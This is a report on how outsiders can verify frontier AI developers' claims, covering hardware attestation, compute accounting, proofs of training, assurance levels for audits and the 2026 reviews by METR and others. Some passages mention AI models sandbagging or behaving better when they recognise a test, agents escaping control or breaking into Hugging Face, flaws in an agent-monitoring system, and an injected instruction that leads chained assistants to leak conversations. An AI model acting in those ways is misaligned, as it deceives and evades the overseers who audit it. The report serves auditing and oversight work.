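Apple originally ran the service only on chips it had designed itself, an approach few other companies could copy. In 2026 it extended the service to Google's cloud, with NVIDIA chips and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that any component that could leak customers' data if compromised has to attest through at least two independent manufacturers, so a forger would have to defeat each of them. Apple was still phasing in all the protections during a preview that summer. A frontier developer with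 similar hardware could now use much of this design to run its models, though Apple's service does not train models.

Attestation still depends on people handling the hardware honestly. Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution before sealing it at the factory, and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. The server gets the certificate that phones look for only after these steps. A signature cannot prove that the staff did this properly, so Apple has accountants examine the process. The *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers the year to April 2026 and contains a favourable opinion on Apple's controls over this process. The auditors gave no opinion on the AI services themselves and did not test physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers.

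### Measuring computing power

A developer might claim that it used a certain amount of computing power to train a model, or that it is not secretly training a bigger one. An auditor could check both claims by accounting for the company's chip time, much as financial auditors account for money. Suppose a developer has 12,000 AI chips and reports using 8,000 of them for 90 days to train its best model. That is 17.3 million of the 25.9 million chip-hours available. The auditor would then ask what the company did with the other 8.6 million. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues suggested this kind of comparison to discover unreported activities.

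Brundage and colleagues found no standard way to measure computing use. Chip-hours don't account for differences in chip speed. Counting calculations is not much better, because a calculation with 8-bit numbers needs less hardware than one with 64-bit numbers, and developers often mix number formats in one training run. A company that builds on an existing model also has to decide whether to count the computing power that went into it. Brundage and colleagues hoped that a detailed trial on one project would show whether a standard was practical. They did not want to make such accounting compulsory for everyone, since it has costs and might not be useful. They were more hopeful about cloud computing, because a few providers could introduce the same method for a large share of AI development.

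The chips' own readings can be misleading. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier jobs could leave a chip reporting 100% use while getting less done, so they restarted the machine before each measurement. NVIDIA's tools for tracing a chip's activity also turn off in confidential mode to avoid leaking protected data, so an auditor who wanted a detailed record of a protected training run would need the attested software to produce it.

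### Proofs of training and of outputs

Developers can use a hash chain to fix the history of a training run. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes that the fingerprint at each step t should cover the current weights Wₜ, the previous fingerprint, and the batch of data Bₜ:

hₜ = Hash(Wₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ))

If the developer gives an auditor the final fingerprint in the chain, it cannot later replace a dataset or checkpoint in the record without the auditor noticing. But the chain does not prove that training on these data produced these weights, because the developer could have recorded harmless datasets while training on others.

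To detect that, a verifier can repeat part of the training. The verifier picks a recorded checkpoint at random, trains it on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the invented developer saved one checkpoint a day for 90 days, repeating three randomly chosen days would take about 3% of the original computing power. If the company had falsified 30 of the 90 days, the probability of catching at least one would be

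1 − (60/90 × 59/89 × 58/88) ≈ 0.71.

If it had falsified only one day, the probability would be just 3%.

To check this kind of proof, the verifier needs the training data, the checkpoints and a cluster like the developer's. Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes among them. The developer also has to store every checkpoint. At two terabytes each, the 90 checkpoints would take up 180 terabytes, and any of them could be stolen.

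A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could use one to show that an answer came from a particular model. The developer would first publish a fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it would supply a proof that weights with this fingerprint, applied to the customer's question, produce this answer. The customer could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any chip manufacturer.

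To create a cryptographic proof of a model's calculations, software turns them into a huge set of equations. It encodes the equations so that if even one is false, the customer's software will almost certainly detect it by testing a few random points. Checking can therefore be quick, but the developer's proof has to cover every step. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token performs about 40 billion multiplications per token, or 20 trillion for a 500-token answer. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer.

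Enclaves require much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, so attestation is more practical for a frontier model's everyday traffic if customers are willing to trust the chip manufacturer. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for small models, or for a few important answers that somebody might dispute. Both methods show only that the model is the stated one, not that it behaves well. A company could also run a different model for customers who never ask for evidence.

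### Testing a model without taking a copy

An auditor may need to test a model more thoroughly than a paying customer can, but the developer has good reason not to hand over the weights. The simplest solution is for the auditor to work at the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2026 that developers show their most sensitive information on site to only some members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. If material is too sensitive even for that, they suggested that an AI system could summarise or analyse it for the auditors.

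Developers can let auditors test a model on the company's computers without any new technology, but the auditor has to trust that the model under test is the one the company sells. If attestation shows that the test machine and the machines that serve customers have the same fingerprint of the weights, the auditor knows that they loaded the same model.

An enclave can also protect the auditor's secrets. For example, an auditor might have 5,000 unpublished questions that test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer saw them, it could train the model to do well on those questions alone. With an enclave, the developer supplies the encrypted weights, the auditor supplies the encrypted questions, and both check the attestation before releasing their keys. The software inside runs the test and releases only the results both sides have agreed on. They need to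 choose these results carefully, because someone who receives enough of a model's answers can use them to imitate it.

Encrypted computation achieves something similar without special hardware. In one version, secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a piece of the secret. Suppose one of the model's weights is 7. The developer splits it into 12 and −5 and sends each number to a different computer. The auditor's test requires multiplying the weight by 3. One computer calculates 12 × 3 = 36 and the other −5 × 3 = −15. The results add up to 21, which is 7 × 3, though neither computer receives the 7. If the 3 must also stay secret, the computers have to exchange extra messages for each multiplication, which makes the method slow for large models.

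Another version, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues thought encrypted computation could let developers share sensitive models for auditing more securely, though it would require more computing and communication. The two highest assurance levels proposed in 2026, which are not yet technically feasible, would probably rely on tools like these.

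### Broken enclaves and weakened signatures

Researchers have broken secure enclaves, in some cases by physically tampering with the machines. This weakness matters more for checking AI developers than for most other uses of enclaves. Customers who rent a server usually want protection against the cloud provider's staff, but an outsider checking an AI developer may need protection against the company that controls physical access to the machines.

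Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might get hold of one of its servers, so it limits how much customer data each server can expose. It gives the system that distributes requests no information about who sent them, and each server can decrypt only a small portion of the total. Model weights are harder to protect this way because the machines that answer questions need a usable copy of them, so compromising a single group of machines might be enough to steal the whole model.

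Attestation and signed logs also depend on digital signatures, which rely on mathematical problems believed to be too hard to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing software bugs will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and that they would not publish their methods. Their statement does not name the algorithms, so readers can't tell from it whether a particular attestation signature is still secure.

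Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged agencies to move to stronger cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the agency called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US government bodies said that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread" threat. Both statements can be true, because replacing cryptography in sensitive systems takes years, and spies can store encrypted data now to read later.

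Anyone who could calculate a chip manufacturer's secret key from its public key could sign a false measurement, and an outsider following the six steps would find that everything matched. Developers can update software to use a new signature algorithm, but a chip may have the old one built in. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports an NSA warning that the mechanisms devices use to check their own basic software can be difficult or impossible to replace after installation. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems, but the manufacturers are responsible for the keys inside the chips the two companies have bought. Coin Insider also reports that 73% of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, already had post-quantum encryption, which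 protects messages crossing the internet but does not help with signatures from older chips.

Old evidence would be at risk too. If a signature algorithm failed in 2028, a forger could create an attestation and date it 2026. A tamper-evident log offers some protection, because the forger would have to insert the attestation into a log whose 2026 fingerprint auditors already hold. The December findings probably don't affect the hash functions behind such logs. OpenAI and Anthropic said that their findings left NIST's post-quantum standards intact, and one of those standards uses signatures built entirely from hash functions.

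Newer algorithms can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Researchers found the attack with the company's own model, and it did not affect any system in use. A developer that relies on attestation should therefore be able to replace its signature algorithm, and an auditor should ask how long that would take and whether it would require buying new chips.

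## Independent audits of AI developers and the four assurance levels

Someone with enough skill and access still has to examine the evidence that tamper-evident logs and attested machines produce. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended a task force on third-party audits. It would bring together developers, policymakers and civil society groups to look for suitable kinds of AI to audit first, work out how to handle trade secrets, and balance the need for standard methods against how quickly the technology was changing.

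*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) left most of the design of independent audits open. Governments could do the auditing themselves, or private expert organisations could, with or without legal powers. One option was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets a required result, such as a certain level of safety, and private firms compete to provide the oversight that achieves it. The paper gave no settled answer on who should pay. It also discussed licensing auditors, but described this as doubtful across so many methods and uses of AI.

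In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a much more detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage had left a policy job at OpenAI in October 2024 and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The paper's 48 authors also included academics and staff of METR, a testing company and an insurance start-up.

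### What counts as an audit

In a frontier AI audit, as the 2026 paper defines it, a third party verifies the developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep but secure access to information that is not public. Testing only the public version of a product is therefore not an audit in this sense, and neither is a review by the company's internal audit department.

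For the invented developer, verification would mean checking whether only the 20 named staff can copy the weights. Evaluation would mean judging whether that restriction is good enough for a model with these abilities. The restriction could be inadequate even if verification confirms that it is in place.

Auditors would look at four areas of risk:

| Risk area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud |
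| Unintended behaviour | an AI agent permanently deletes important files |
| Information security | theft of model weights, leaks of customer data, sabotage of a model |
| Emergent social harm | emotional dependence on an AI system, encouragement of self-harm |

Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. Every case fitted the list except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did no great harm. This is some evidence that the list is complete, though the comparison can't cover harms nobody has reported or that have not happened yet. Brundage and colleagues left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI, because they wanted to cover harms that an auditor can link directly to something a company did or failed to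 do.

In each area, auditors would compare the company with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Brundage and colleagues admit that existing rules mostly require a company to have a safety policy without saying what must be in it. Like an ISO 27001 auditor, an AI auditor might therefore find that a company faithfully follows a weak policy. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own methods and success criteria instead of confirming the company's.

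Before publication, the company could correct factual errors and put its objections on record, but it could not change the conclusions. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary with the auditors' statement that it is fair.

### Correct findings that mislead

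The scope gap in ISO 27001 certificates is an example of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. They describe three others, and to avoid such errors they want auditors to look at a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models.

The first is to examine one model and overlook the rest. A developer usually has many models at once, including unfinished versions, research models, and versions adapted for particular customers. Suppose the invented developer's main model refuses to help with cyberattacks 99 times out of 100, and the auditors confirm this. The company may also run a version without those refusals so that its staff can test the model's hacking skills. If 200 employees can use that version, the main model's good result is weak evidence about the risk.

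After an audit, a developer can also change a model's behaviour in minutes by editing its standing instructions, the filters around it or the tools it can use. For example, a filter might give each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and block anything above 50. If an engineer raises the limit to 80 after customers complain, the product will answer every request that scores between 51 and 80. The auditors' finding will then be out of date, even though the weights are unchanged.

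The third mistake is to assume that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe. Suppose the invented developer has two AI assistants. One can read customers' conversations but can't send anything outside the company. The other can send emails but can't read conversations. Each could pass an audit on its own. If the company then lets the first pass notes to the second, an attacker who hides an instruction in a customer's message might get the assistants to email other people's conversations to an outside address.

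Auditors can reduce the second problem by monitoring the systems continuously. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and should lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes in a way that matters. Things that change slowly, such as how managers make decisions, would need a thorough review only once or twice a year. The main remedy for the other two problems is a wider audit, which costs more.

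### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), since few companies will pay for the most thorough audit every time. The level indicates how much confidence an audit justifies, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's security is terrible.

| Level | Assurance | Length | Rough cost | When it would be possible (January 2026 estimate) |
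|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | limited | a few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | already |
| AAL-2 | moderate | months at least | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | high | several years | several million dollars a year | perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | very high | continuous | several million dollars a year | perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

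At **AAL-1**, a small team examines one AI system. It queries several versions of the model, with and without safety filters, and runs its own unpublished tests for skills such as hacking. It also reads some internal documents and interviews a few key staff, but largely trusts the company's written statements. The team should notice dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and safety policies that plainly conflict with the company's own documents. It would probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, policies that staff ignore in practice, models that the company did not mention, and deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call this an audit.

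An AAL-1 team cannot find out who can copy a model's weights by querying the model, so it would have to judge the invented developer's claim from documents and interviews. It could report that the access policy lists 20 people and that the head of security confirmed the number. If an organisation chart showed 35 administrators for the training cluster, the team could ask why. Without such a discrepancy, its report would add little to the company's own claim.

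At **AAL-2**, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get partial ("grey-box") access to the inner workings of important systems, along with samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company uses its chips, unredacted safety cases and information about past incidents. They repeat some of the company's own tests, try extensively to break the safeguards, and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use, and interview staff in several departments to find out whether people follow the written procedures.

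Auditors at this level can catch carelessness, basic security failures and companies that report only their best test results. For instance, they could report that they reproduced the company's tests of a model's abilities and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. They could still miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in systems they did not sample.

At the invented developer, AAL-2 auditors could compare every account's access rights with the list of 20 names and try to get round the rule that a second person must approve copying. They might conclude that, on the systems they examined, only those 20 people could open the weights. But if one of the company's 40 storage systems held a forgotten checkpoint and the auditors picked 15 systems at random, there would be about a 63% chance that they missed it.

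At **AAL-3**, the auditors stay for years and can examine any system, process or decision. They have white-box access, including to the weights and the model's internal activity. They review major training runs and releases as the company decides on them, monitor its systems automatically, and account for its computing power using cryptographic records. They could therefore state that the company had done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They should detect most concealment, but might miss it if someone tampered with the monitoring, if several parties colluded, or if the chips were compromised before they arrived.

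AAL-3 auditors could search all of the invented developer's storage and get an alert whenever a new copy of the weights appeared. They could then report that they had found no copy outside the approved store since monitoring began. It would be much harder to rule out that a researcher had left with a copy on a USB stick the year before. Brundage and colleagues consider small actions with large consequences, such as this one, hard to detect.

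At **AAL-4**, the auditors assume that the company has plenty of money and will cheat if it can. Several teams that share no tools or suppliers work separately, carry out unannounced inspections, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They use tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation throughout, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" and have in mind agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. The auditors could certify that the company had kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts at evasion. They should find even fairly small hidden training runs, but not entirely new methods of evasion or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 suggest that such flaws are a real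 possibility.

The fictional developer's rewritten claim covers one model for one year and excludes attackers with the resources of leading state hackers. AAL-4 auditors could probably support this claim about as strongly as anyone could, but they could not support the original claim that "nobody" outside the group can copy the weights.

### An AAL-2 audit and an ISO 27001 audit

If the invented developer wanted an outsider to look at its research division, it could already choose between these two kinds of audit.

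| | ISO 27001, all 600 staff in scope | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | about 16.5 auditor days at first, then 5.5 a year | months |
| Cost | roughly €6,600 to €20,600 for the first audit | $1 million or more |
| Main question | does the management system meet the standard? | are the company's safety and security claims true, and are its practices good enough? |
| Access | ISMS records, interviews, tests of some controls | safety cases, training logs, chip records, models without their safeguards |
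| Who approves the auditor | a national accreditation body | nobody yet |
| Who may pay | the company | the company, within limits |

An AAL-2 audit costs dozens of times more than ISO 27001 certification and examines the security of model weights in much more depth, though its auditors could use an ISO 27001 certificate as a starting point. Brundage and colleagues note that methods for checking how well a company protects its weights are much less developed than those for conventional security audits.

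The rules on auditor independence are currently more solid for ISO 27001 than for the AI assurance levels, because accreditation bodies already enforce the ISO 27001 rules. For AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues want accredited auditors who disclose their terms, avoid relying on one client for much of their income, and observe a waiting period before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. These rules are stricter on paper, but somebody still has to adopt and enforce them. The proposal would bar companies from paying their auditors only from AAL-3 upward.

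### Reviews of frontier developers since 2025

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) one of the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts, so METR could also judge whether the redactions were reasonable. METR agreed with Anthropic's risk assessment. Three of the 48 authors who gave the review this grade worked at METR, though AAL-1 is the lowest level and they had little to gain from it.

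METR was more critical in its next review of this kind, in March 2026. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak and suspected that the model might behave better when it recognised a test (METR, 2026). It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that auditors do not have before a release.

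In May 2026, an outside review by METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), cited METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

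Several reviews in 2026 went beyond AAL-1 in some way. Nobody seems to have published an official grade for any of them, so they have to be compared with the definition of AAL-2.

From 16 February to 16 March, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. By focusing on internal use, the assessment avoided the mistake of looking only at public products. But it covered four companies in one month, while AAL-2 requires months for a single company.

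In July and August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to test the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some staff, and found new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI got a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The access was close to AAL-2, but the review lasted only three weeks and covered one system.

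The strongest candidate is METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, published on 5 November. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The study meets the requirement for length and probably much of the requirement for access. However, METR was mainly measuring the pace of progress, so the study provides much less evidence about whether the company's safeguards work. Anthropic also redacted a good deal. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details would help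 competitors go faster.

None of these reviews fully matches AAL-2, though together they cover much of it. Anthropic's newest arrangement could come closer. In October the company gave six METR researchers computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedding auditors this way as a low-tech route to the continuous monitoring that the two highest levels require. By early December the METR team had been there for about seven weeks.

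METR is the only organisation with this degree of access. Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier get less information but can publish without asking permission. Those in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic decides each evaluator's tier and can still turn evaluators away altogether. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported in September that the company had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight, which seems a fair question as long as the company can choose its reviewers.

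### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on what employees will tell them. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute that followed was largely about their contacts with outside evaluators.

METR had investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, with Korbak as OpenAI's main technical contact. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way Korbak communicated with METR, but gave this reason only verbally and without details. Korbak added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni reported being told that the reason was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The three believed that OpenAI had really dismissed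 them for pressing safety concerns. In an open letter, they asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI denied this. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who sympathised with the researchers, notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. The company said publicly that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

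Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses the three of mishandling. A company has good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may be unable to describe the leak without repeating the secret. But if the researchers' account is right, OpenAI punished people for doing what an audit requires. The damage to auditing could be similar either way, since employees who don't know what they may tell an auditor will probably say less. A short list of forbidden subjects like Anthropic's would help, because employees could check it before talking to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend written agreements on what auditors may see, quick mediation of disputes, and protected channels for whistleblowers.

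The summary of the July and August review came out on 22 October, about three weeks after the dismissals, which is some evidence that OpenAI did not cut METR off. But the evaluators had done that work before the dispute began, so a new review would be better evidence.

### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. In January 2026 METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

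A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. At $1 million each, ten AAL-2 audits a year would cost $10 million, so METR's commitments alone could pay for seven years of them if METR did nothing else. But these audits need specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning, and most people who understand frontier models well work for or own shares in the companies that build them.

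Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to address the shortage. Large professional firms could hire specialists as subcontractors, which may be why Anthropic has brought in the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Academics and graduate students could train as auditors. People who recently left a frontier developer could do narrow technical jobs within an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit.

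More auditors would help only if they were good, so the 2026 paper also proposes an accreditation programme. Individuals would first show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity or information security. This partly addresses the doubts raised in 2020 about a single licence for everything. Organisations could be accredited based on their qualified staff and quality controls, and governments could require accreditation when buying AI services.

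A new body would oversee the auditors. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The new body would set standards, inspect audits (perhaps by having a second auditor repeat one) and withdraw credentials. AI companies or audit firms might try to control it, so Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both industries. Until it exists, the main check on auditors is their reputation.

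Another objection is that good auditors may still lack good methods. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the 2026 paper, said evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. This is a serious problem for claims about how a model will behave, but it matters less for claims like the invented developer's, which auditors can check by looking at accounts, storage and logs.

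Developers worry that evaluators working inside one company might take its secrets to another. At OpenAI, the evaluators had to use company devices that never left the building. Evaluators can also be hacked. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds the secrets of several developers will attract more capable attackers.

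### Who pays, and who pays AVERI

The Gujarat experiment showed how badly auditors can behave when the audited company chooses and pays them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest with Enron, which paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An unfavourable audit could have cost the firm both fees.

In other fields, a firm that gets more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client often counts as too dependent on it. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each one below 15%, and few firms could find that many. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would suit frontier AI. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. They recommend none of these because there is little evidence on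 how well they work, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, which avoids part of the problem. But it needs free access to the companies' models, and it can't review a company that refuses. An evaluator that needs access may be tempted to soften its findings, just as one that needs fees would be. After METR's unfavourable review of May 2026, Anthropic kept working with it and gave it more access five months later, but one case can't show how a company would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

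AVERI's funding has also raised questions. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* lists employees of leading AI companies among its donors, along with the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI risks. Two of the company's staff co-wrote the 2026 paper, in which Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would make AI easier to insure and that insurers would be natural employers for auditors. The company could therefore gain business if others followed the paper's advice.

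AVERI's defenders can reasonably reply that an insurer loses money when it relies on a bad audit, so its interests are closer to the public's than an AI developer's are. The paper lists its authors' employers and stops short of recommending that insurers pay. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as a think tank that is not trying to be the auditor itself, though it plans some pilot audits. Donations from AI companies' employees are harder to interpret. These donors may want more scrutiny of their employers, as Brundage believes, but they may also hold shares in them.

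Readers can judge the paper's arguments on their merits, whoever paid for them. The conflict of interest matters more for the parts they have to take on trust, such as the estimates of what each level would cost and when it would be possible. The AAL-2 estimate of early to mid-2026 already looks somewhat optimistic.

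## Who requires proof: laws, buyers and insurers

The invented developer certified its customer service because buyers of that service wanted a certificate. Nobody has yet required it to prove that only 20 people can copy its weights. Pressure for stronger evidence can come from legislators, customers or insurers, and since 2025 legislators have done the most. These are the main rules and frameworks as of December 2026:

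| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must show | Who checks | Does an ISO certificate count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers of AI for uses such as hiring, from December 2027 | a quality management system, accurate and secure products | usually the provider itself | as supporting evidence |
| EU Code of Practice | makers of the most capable models, if they sign | security measures, outside tests of models | the EU's AI Office | as supporting evidence |
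| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | the largest frontier developers | a published safety framework | state authorities | developers can cite it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | the largest frontier developers | that they follow their framework | an independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | developers can cite it |
| California's SB 813 | no developer | nothing, unless they volunteer | auditors designated by the state | auditors may be able to reuse earlier work |
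| US federal framework | developers who volunteer | new models, before release | the federal government | unknown |

### Harmonised standards in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Article 17 requires the provider of such a system to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product. A provider can choose how to show that it complies, but following a harmonised standard makes this much easier. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards for particular legal requirements at the European Commission's request. If the Commission then cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities have to presume that a company following it meets the requirement it covers, unless they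 have evidence to the contrary. A company that doesn't follow such a standard has to show by other means that it complies.

The Commission has not cited ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 for this purpose, and both would leave gaps. ISO 42001 lets an organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights whatever the provider finds acceptable. ISO 27001 concerns an organisation's information, while Article 15 of the Act requires the AI system itself to withstand attacks such as the poisoning of its training data. The bank with the biased loan model would probably fall under these rules, because the Act treats most AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its ISO certificates would help it produce records and procedures, but it would still have to show that it met each legal requirement. For most high-risk systems that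 are not part of another product, the provider makes this assessment itself, so the result is a first-party declaration.

CEN and CENELEC have published the first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes how the October 2025 draft turns Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit. According to a July 2026 website update by Lumenova AI (2025), which sells AI governance software, the Commission had not yet cited the standard, so companies using it did not yet benefit from the presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was therefore premature in calling it a harmonised standard. Once cited, EN 18286 should cover the main part of Article 17 and the duty to write technical documentation before selling a system. It will not cover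 cybersecurity, for which CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate standard that had not been published by the end of July.

Slow progress on standards has delayed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply to AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, which adds that legislators wanted companies to have the standards before they had to comply.

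### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, or show in another way that they meet the law. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies (statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*). The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

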